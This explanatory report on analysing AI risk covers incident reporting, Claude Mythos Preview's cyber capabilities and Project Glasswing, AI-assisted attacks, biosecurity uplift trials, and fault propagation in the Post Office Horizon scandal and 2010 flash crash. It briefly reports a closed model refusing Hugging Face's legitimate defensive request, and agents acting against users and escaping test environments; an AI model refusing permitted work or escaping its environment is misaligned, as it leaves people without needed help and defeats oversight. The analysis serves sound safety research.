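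Aviation also has a way to learn from mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

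The AI industry has the beginnings of such a record. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments. The report drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So the industry knew about this hazard in general while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand particular cases. But the companies had chosen what to share, and a yearly report cannot warn another company within days.

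### How much investigation has done for aviation

A passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight was about 39 times smaller in 2018–22 than in 1968–77. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Nobody can say how much of this improvement is due to investigators. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, navigation improved, and pilots trained in better simulators. There was also no comparison group of countries that flew the same planes without investigating crashes. Investigators' contribution is easiest to trace for single causes, such as wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can force a plane down near the ground. According to NASA, wind shear contributed to 26 major US airliner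 accidents and 620 deaths between 1964 and 1985. Investigators repeatedly identified it in crashes, and after one at Dallas in 1985, the government required new training and detection equipment. Such accidents have been rare in the United States since the mid-1990s.

A broader test began in 1998, when American regulators and airlines aimed to cut the risk of death by 80 per cent in ten years. They ranked causes from past investigations, chose remedies together, and later added data from ordinary flights. They reported a fall of 83 per cent, though fatal crashes were already so rare that some of the fall could be due to luck. It seems that the industry learned from investigations which problems to fix, and that the fixes then required engineers, money and a regulator willing to impose them, since the NTSB can only make recommendations.

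Frontier AI would gain less than aviation has from investigating accidents alone. Airlines learned from hundreds of crashes that each left the industry intact, and planes changed slowly enough that the previous year's lessons still applied. Minor AI incidents are frequent enough to learn from in this way, so they are worth recording, but a catastrophe might not leave anyone the chance to apply its lessons.

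### Signs an outsider can check

The time between an event and its discovery, which an assessor can work out from published dates, is a simple measure of whether an organisation notices trouble. It was about nine days for the Hugging Face intrusion, 72 days for the false tip and some eight months for Anthropic's January case. If later incidents are discovered faster, monitoring has probably improved. It also matters who found the problem, because a company that usually hears about its failures from victims or journalists is not noticing them itself.

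The number of incidents an organisation reports is a poor way to assess it. Anthropic looked worse after October because it had searched its records and published what it found, while a company that reports nothing may not have looked. An assessor can learn more from what the reports contain. A report that covers only the model's behaviour and the technical repairs leaves out who received the warnings and why those people carried on.

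Companies that act on warnings also leave evidence, such as delayed launches and interrupted tests. The best examples come before any public harm, as with Anthropic's month-long freeze, because almost every company pauses something after a scandal. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. That decision was costly, but it followed a breach. The assessor can also ask which post has the power to stop a test overnight, whether its holder has ever used that power, and whether someone else has to approve the restart.

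Published policies are much weaker evidence of how an organisation behaves. They can be borrowed language, or what Kroll and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", and leave the organisation's decisions unchanged. This need not involve bad faith. OpenAI already had an incident response plan before July 2026, and wrote afterwards that it was strengthening the plan and how it carried it out. Uber had a rule against phones, and NASA had a launch constraint that a manager could waive. A policy becomes useful evidence when it is specific enough for others to tell whether it was broken. "We take warnings seriously" fits almost any conduct, but anyone with the alert logs can check whether staff paused a test within 30 minutes of an alert.

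## Identifying what stands between a dangerous capability and deliberate harm

Even a careful developer can release a model that someone else deliberately uses to do harm. How much harm follows depends on what that person must still do even with the model's help. An analyst can list the remaining steps and ask whether AI removes each one and who guards it.

### The steps an attacker still has to complete

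A malicious actor needs a motive, access to a capable model, and either materials or a target within reach. The actor must then carry out the attack and get past the target's defences, and the damage depends on how well the victims respond and recover. Making one step easier raises the danger only as far as the other steps allow. A model that explains a difficult procedure adds little danger if its users still can't buy the materials, but much more if they lacked only the explanation.

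*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts safeguards by where they act on the path to harm. It divides that path into development of a capability, its diffusion to users, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. A developer can act on the first two stages by leaving a dangerous ability out of a model or limiting who can use it. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that take the capability and its spread as given and reduce the resulting harm. These measures work by avoidance (making harmful use harder or more costly), defence (making an attempt less likely to succeed) or remedy (limiting the damage after an attempt succeeds).

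One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups (avoidance). The grid's operators could use AI to find and fix flaws in their software (defence). Hospitals could keep backup generators, and cities could practise restarting the grid (remedies).

| Step | Who guards it | Type of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Police and courts that make punishment likely | Avoidance |
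| Access to a model | Developers and cloud companies | Limits on the capability or its diffusion |
| Materials or target | Suppliers that check their customers, operators that keep machines off the internet | Avoidance |
| Execution | Often nobody | Usually none |
| The target's defences | Software makers and security staff | Defence |
| Response and recovery | Emergency services, organisations with working backups | Remedy |

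The execution stage of a harmful plan often has no institutional safeguard, because the work has been hard enough to keep most people out. If an AI model removes that difficulty, the stage is left unprotected. An analyst should therefore look for steps protected only by their difficulty.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In computer security, AI has removed much of that difficulty. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it had found was 27 years old.

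Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks. Using a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning. The ability came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working alone, without training specifically for this work.

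The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it got stuck in a second simulation built around industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

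Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The tests are therefore strong evidence of how well the model can carry out an attack, but they provide only weak evidence about whether that attack would get past an alert security team.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the company limited diffusion to give others time for defence.

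The programme was most useful to organisations that were already good at security. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that a private company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. They also expected the model to do best on software that resembled its training data, such as browsers and widely used open-source programs. It would do worse on medical devices and industrial controls without expert help, but an attacker who knew those systems could provide that help.

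Anthropic partly addressed the choice of partners in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and acknowledged that the first group had included few from power, water and healthcare. It also let partners share their findings with regulators, maintainers and other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

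### Why finding flaws is no longer the hard part

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic also used Mythos to search open-source software, which many commercial products contain. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and their fixes came slowly.

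Each finding needs human work. Usually an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The maintainers then have to understand the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and publish it. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the possible flaws the model had found. Later percentages are often based only on the flaws that Anthropic had reported, so they are not comparable with the April figure. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new figures on 2 November.

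| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both shares rose, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicate others, and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

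Critics think the findings are less impressive than they sound. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. But Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked. Both figures can be right, because the curl reports came from a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and the reviewers count a flaw as real even if its maintainers see no reason to fix it.

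VulnCheck, a security company, counts only 217 fixes, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that number. VulnCheck's count comes from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 figure covers every patch Anthropic knows of. On either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

VulnCheck also argues that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is too few to show whether Anthropic's findings are more or less dangerous than usual. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. At that rate, about one exploited flaw would be expected among 442. The count also leaves out any flaw that defenders fix before attackers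 can use it.

Organisations that control their own code fix flaws much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. Business customers using a security tool that Anthropic built on one of its public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their programmers are paid to do the work and need nobody else's permission. Where volunteers lack the time to fix flaws, funding maintainers may reduce risk more than building a better model for finding flaws.

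### What attackers had done by autumn 2026

A patch protects only those who install it, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong. AI speeds up that comparison. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds, although the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled during 2026. Most of the growth in exploited flaws involved flaws that were already public, and Google suggested that faster comparison with AI may be the reason.

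In September, Google had not seen criminals run fully automatic attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November it had seen such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), which reported that researchers had discovered a server on which AI models analysed new patches, wrote attacks and launched them with no human involved. The FBI warned the same month that attackers were using an AI security-testing tool against organisations in healthcare, energy and other sectors.

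The cost of an attack has also fallen. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, described a hacker whose AI agents tried to enter more than 1,200 websites from late September and breached about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than nine in ten attempts failed, so the targets' defences still mattered. But each attempt cost only about $4, and each success about $50. At that price, an attacker can profit from victims who would not have been worth a skilled person's time, so AI affects the motive to attack as well as the ability to carry it out.

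Access to models remains an obstacle for attackers, but they can sometimes get around it. Google named the cost of the best models as one of the main barriers. Some attackers break into companies' cloud accounts and use the victims' AI services, which in some cases has cost the victims more than $100,000 in a day. Others use models that anyone can download.

*AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public tally of published reports, lists 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November in which attackers used or probably used AI, compared with 80 in 2025. In 79 of the 177, AI carried out part of the attack itself. The tally can't show how many attacks took place, because victims often don't report them and companies have become more eager to look for AI. Together with Google's observations, it supports the modest conclusion that AI-assisted attacks are now common and that fast attacks on known flaws are a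 bigger part of the problem than exotic new ones.

### Why phones fare better than hospitals

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Barath Raghavan distinguish systems by how easily their owners can confirm a flaw and patch it. Both are easier for phones, browsers and large internet services. A few companies control the software, test fixes automatically and send them to users within days. Industrial machines, electrical transformers and old banking systems may go years without an update, and some can't be updated at all. A hospital may have to wait for a device's manufacturer to approve a fix and then take the device out of use while patients need it.

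Suppose that attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published patch into an attack and now need four. (These figures are hypothetical, though Google saw attackers exploit one flaw within four days of its disclosure.) A phone maker that updates all its phones in 14 days used to finish before the first attack, but its users are now exposed for 10 days. If a hospital takes 180 days to update its systems, the time it is exposed grows from 150 days to 176.

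The hospital was already exposed for months at a time. It was partly protected because few skilled attackers had time to target it, and cheap AI agents weaken that protection. The phone maker can respond by updating faster. For equipment that nobody can patch, Schneier and Raghavan recommend a strictly controlled layer around it, such as a firewall that stops the machine from communicating freely with the internet, so that fewer people can reach the remaining flaw.

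Hospitals and power grids are also more vulnerable, because an interruption can kill people. Their plans for limiting the harm from an attack deserve as much attention as software patches. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week would suffer less from any cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### How far the history of bug-finding tools applies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, find some reassurance in the past. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program enormous numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and more money to run tests. Fuzzers became a standard part of defence, and governments did not need to restrict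 them.

Carlini and colleagues make the same comparison and also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. But their results show two limits to the comparison. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in a popular video program that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed. More important, a fuzzer only produces a crash, and an expert must work out whether the crash is useful and build an attack from it. Mythos could do that work for people with no training, so it made execution easier as well as discovery.

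Whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) can differ from one system to another. Defenders of a browser can search for flaws before release and ship fixes quickly, so better AI may well favour them. Defenders of a twenty-year-old control system may gain little from learning about flaws they can't repair. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that earlier transitions hurt people; at one point, teenagers could bring down leading websites.

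### Biology still requires materials and practice

Someone planning a biological attack needs physical materials, specialised equipment and skills that come from practice. Institutions have checks on several of these. Suppliers can check who is buying and why, laboratories can control who uses their equipment, and colleagues can notice work that makes no sense. Good advice from an AI model does not remove those checks, but it might reduce the need for training.

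Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial split 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks chosen to stand in for work that worries biosecurity experts. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

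The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with AI providing no benefit or more than doubling a novice's chances. So few people finished the whole series that the trial could have missed even a large effect on completion.

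AI helps novices far more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that required no laboratory, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on skill was still a barrier for novices using the models of 2025. Neither result is strong evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill. Models have improved considerably since the laboratory trial, so analysts should retest this barrier regularly.

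Screening orders for synthetic DNA adds a barrier at a different step. Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. The group estimates that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

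That figure overstates the protection, because someone with bad intentions can look for a supplier outside the group. If four in five suppliers screen every order perfectly, a buyer who picks one at random will fail 80 per cent of the time, but a buyer who knows which one doesn't screen will never fail. Screening is also imperfect. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers orders that should have raised concern, and 36 filled them.

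Governments have been slow to close these gaps. The United States tied screening to federal research funding in 2024, which left out buyers who don't use federal money. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise the policy, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. A law covering every supplier would do more than stricter checks by companies that already screen, and it would keep careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. Manufacturers of laboratory machines that make DNA on site would need to add similar controls.

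Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how quickly defenders can respond. A phone maker can send a fix to a billion devices in days, but a new vaccine needs months of testing and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it. Because this response is slower in biology, early safeguards matter more there.

### Should governments restrict models or strengthen society?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover. They argue that restricting models relies on a single barrier that will not last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to control more and more, from downloadable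 models to published research, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still undo these controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US orders that temporarily blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 had at least some of these features. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

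In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology but asks what follows if it is wrong. He notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI that builds better AI might produce dangerous abilities faster than laws and institutions can adjust. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the essay, Thompson also argues that AI is abnormal because its risks can surprise even its developers, which could justify banning the sale of products that are too dangerous.

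Mythos partly supports Thompson, because Anthropic did not set out to train the model's hacking skills. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that backups, spare capacity and well-staffed hospitals help against dangers that nobody predicted. But these general preparations can't replace specific ones, such as a patch for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Surprising abilities are therefore a good reason to test models before release. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing of this kind a mild intervention that could help defenders prepare. The disagreement is about licences for models and limits on downloadable ones.

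Those limits can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it first asked a closed model for help, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as dangerous. Forlini reported that the company then used GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model. However, a developer can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, which strengthens the case for caution about releasing the most capable models for download.

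The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that restriction can be useful even if it doesn't last. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation but also recommend releasing powerful models in stages, to give society more time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in part, so the remaining disagreement is about what defenders would do with the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. If the government can't deliver resilience, imperfect restriction has to be compared with weak resilience, and restriction looks better than it does in their essay.

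The value of a delay depends on how fast the defenders can work. In nine months, a browser maker that publishes fixes every four weeks can publish nine or ten rounds of them. A hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years will have replaced about 7 per cent of them. Without further support, the browser maker benefits more from the delay, although the hospital needs it more. The hospital could still use the nine months to put its scanners behind a firewall, test its backups and rehearse working without computers, but only if somebody pays for the staff to do it.

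## Tracing how a fault spreads or is stopped once a system is in use

A system can also do serious harm when nobody attacks it, because all software makes mistakes. The harm from a mistake depends on whether people act on it, whether other systems pick it up and whether anyone can stop it. An analyst can trace an error outwards from the system and look for whatever repeats it, passes it on or stops it. In Britain, errors in post office accounts led to criminal convictions over more than a decade, while in the United States a sharp fall in share prices ended within minutes. Official investigators have examined both cases closely. Neither involved advanced AI, but the same kinds of contracts, courts and markets will have to deal with the errors of AI systems.

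### How accounting errors became convictions

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices, usually alongside a shop. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees already knew at the time that the system could show losses that had never happened.

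A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how ordinary these errors could be. The screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed Enter repeatedly, and each press recorded another £8,000. After four entries, Horizon had recorded £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The sub-postmasters' contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. The Post Office treated Horizon's shortfalls as such losses and demanded the money, and many sub-postmasters paid from their savings. (In 2019 the High Court ruled that the clause covered only real losses, which the Post Office had to prove.) Each payment hid the fault, because the accounts then balanced and nobody had a reason to investigate.

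A sub-postmaster who could not pay was in a worse position. The branch could not begin a new accounting period until she had declared the accounts correct, and Horizon gave her no way to dispute a figure. Some sub-postmasters signed accounts they knew were wrong, hoping the missing money would turn up. False accounting is a crime, so the software error had now led to what looked like an offence, with a signature as evidence.

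In England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute such a case itself. It had its own investigators and lawyers, and it was also the supposed victim. According to the inquiry, it probably charged many people with both theft and false accounting. Defence lawyers would have advised many of them to admit false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably mean prison. A guilty plea meant that no trial tested the Horizon data, and gave the Post Office another apparent confirmation that the data was right.

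However, public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and they relied on Horizon data too, so the Post Office's power to prosecute was not the whole problem. Independent prosecutors are a useful safeguard only if they check the evidence themselves.

### Why the courts did not catch the errors

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, partly because computers had become so common that proving this each time was a burden. Courts went back to presuming that a machine had worked unless there was evidence that it had not. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) notes that the official law reform body had made clear in 1997 that this presumption would cover computers.

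A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have gone wrong, and whoever relies on the evidence must then prove that it worked, according to *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) by EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the system. The sub-postmasters did not have the access that Fujitsu and the Post Office had.

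The presumption can also lead courts to misjudge probability. In a hypothetical network of 12,000 branches, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false shortfall in any month, Horizon would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still produce 12 false shortfalls a month. If staff stole from four other branches in the same month, 12 of the 16 shortfalls, or three in four, would be false. A court trying one of these cases needs to know what share of shortfalls comes from errors, which can be high even when the system is almost always right.

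The same figures show why isolation mattered so much. A single sub-postmaster would wait 83 years on average for a false shortfall, so anyone who met one would probably think it unique. The Post Office, however, would see one every two or three days. Many sub-postmasters later testified that its helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. Conviction isolated people further, because neighbours turned on them and some felt forced to move.

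When it opened a review of the presumption in 2025, the UK government instead attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Those failures were important. In 2013 one of the Post Office's lawyers advised that a Fujitsu expert had not told courts about faults he knew of, and the Post Office stopped its prosecutions that year. But poor disclosure does more damage when the law requires the defendant to find the fault, so the two explanations support each other.

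Sub-postmasters overcame their isolation by forming an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them sued together. In 2019 the High Court accepted their main claims, some twenty years after the first complaints.

### What the scandal has cost so far

The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and many of them suffered the same hostility. Families told the Post Office that 13 people had taken their own lives because of false shortfalls. Williams could not establish the cause of each death but thinks it a real possibility that the shortfalls led to them. At least 59 others told the inquiry that they had thought about suicide, and ten of them attempted it.

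Courts began quashing the convictions in 2020, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest. By early 2026 that law had quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). This excludes those the courts had already quashed and those Scotland dealt with under its own law. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in total, and 87 per cent of claims had been settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

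It is still unclear who will be held responsible for the Post Office Horizon scandal. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes of his report were some months away. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police were concentrating on 15 suspects in late November and did not expect to finish preparing the files for prosecutors before late 2027.

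The presumption was still in force in March 2026. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records members of the House of Lords discussing a planned change to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called the change a "quick fix" and asked how somebody could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system behind it. The same record includes a proposed amendment that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine records would remain easy to use, but the prosecution would have to defend a disputed one.

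Reformers also have to decide which records a new rule should cover. The ministry wants it to cover what software generates, including AI outputs, but not what a device merely records, such as a text message. Researchers at Probable Futures, a project on AI in law enforcement, want developers and prosecutors to prove that a system is reliable. They also want prosecutors to accept that a system's known error rate can be evidence for the defence.

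### Twenty minutes on the stock market

Horizon's errors spread slowly, leaving plenty of time to stop them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, by contrast, US share prices fell and recovered so fast that hardly anyone had time to think. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American markets, reconstructed the events in a joint report, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

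Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of 500 large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

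High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then tried to sell them. They sold largely to one another, which raised the trading volume, and the fund's program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would increase its sales from 1,800 a minute to 4,500, even if no new investors were buying.

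Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors on the selling side sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those on the buying side bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent in the last four and a half minutes of that period.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers had come back, and the price steadied and then rose.

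The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, finishing at 2:51, while the market was rising. The selling alone therefore cannot explain the fall. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much, and the pause gave buyers time to return.

One event cannot prove how much the pause helped. The exchange's safeguard paused trading only because the fall was extreme, and an extreme fall may be close to its end anyway. The official account also missed the trading of Navinder Sarao in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had added to the pressure on prices that day. He later pleaded guilty.

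The pause applied only to the E-Mini, but the trouble had already reached individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply. This was sensible for each firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares in large companies sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before.

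The exchanges cancelled those trades the same evening. They reversed every trade beyond a fixed limit, so nobody had to prove that a particular computer had malfunctioned, as sub-postmasters had to. The limit was crude, since an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price got nothing back, but cancelling the trades repaired most of the worst errors.

### Circuit breakers and their side effects

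A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States already had one for the whole market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger it. Within weeks regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. From 2013 they replaced these with price bands, which for most large companies are 5 per cent above and below the recent average price. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for the whole market to a fall of 7 per cent in a day, with further thresholds at 13 and 20 per cent.

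An expert committee that advised the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Longer pauses also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the new price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders could not work out a basket's value while trading in some of those shares was paused. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. Exchanges later changed how they restart trading.

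A circuit breaker can also cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after they fell 7 per cent. Prices reached both limits on its first day. Three days later they reached both again within half an hour of the market opening, and regulators suspended the breaker. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a breaker can make prices swing more as they approach its limit.

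The gap between the limits probably matters. In China, trading ended for the day if prices fell just two more percentage points after the first halt, whereas the first and second American limits are six points apart. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American prices reached the first limit on four days but never reached the second.

### Ten hospitals and one supplier

An error can also reach many places at once when they all depend on the same thing. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing their computer systems. The expected number of hospital outages is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year, whether they use separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated or share one supplier whose failure stops all ten. But sharing a supplier raises the chance that all ten fail in the same year from 0.01¹⁰, which is practically nil, to 1 per cent.

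Suppose also that the region can treat everyone if one or two hospitals are out of action, but not if three are. The last column of the table describes a shared supplier that is ten times more reliable.

| In one year | Separate suppliers | One shared supplier | A better shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of outages | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one outage | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
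| Chance of three or more | 0.011% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of all ten | Practically nil | 1% | 0.1% |

The better supplier cuts the expected number of outages to a tenth but makes it nearly nine times as likely that too many hospitals will fail in the same year. The table understates the advantage of separate suppliers, because three unrelated outages in one year would seldom happen on the same day. Each hospital acts sensibly when it chooses the most reliable supplier, but none of them bears the full consequences of the extra danger to the region. A health authority that adds up expected outages will also miss this danger.

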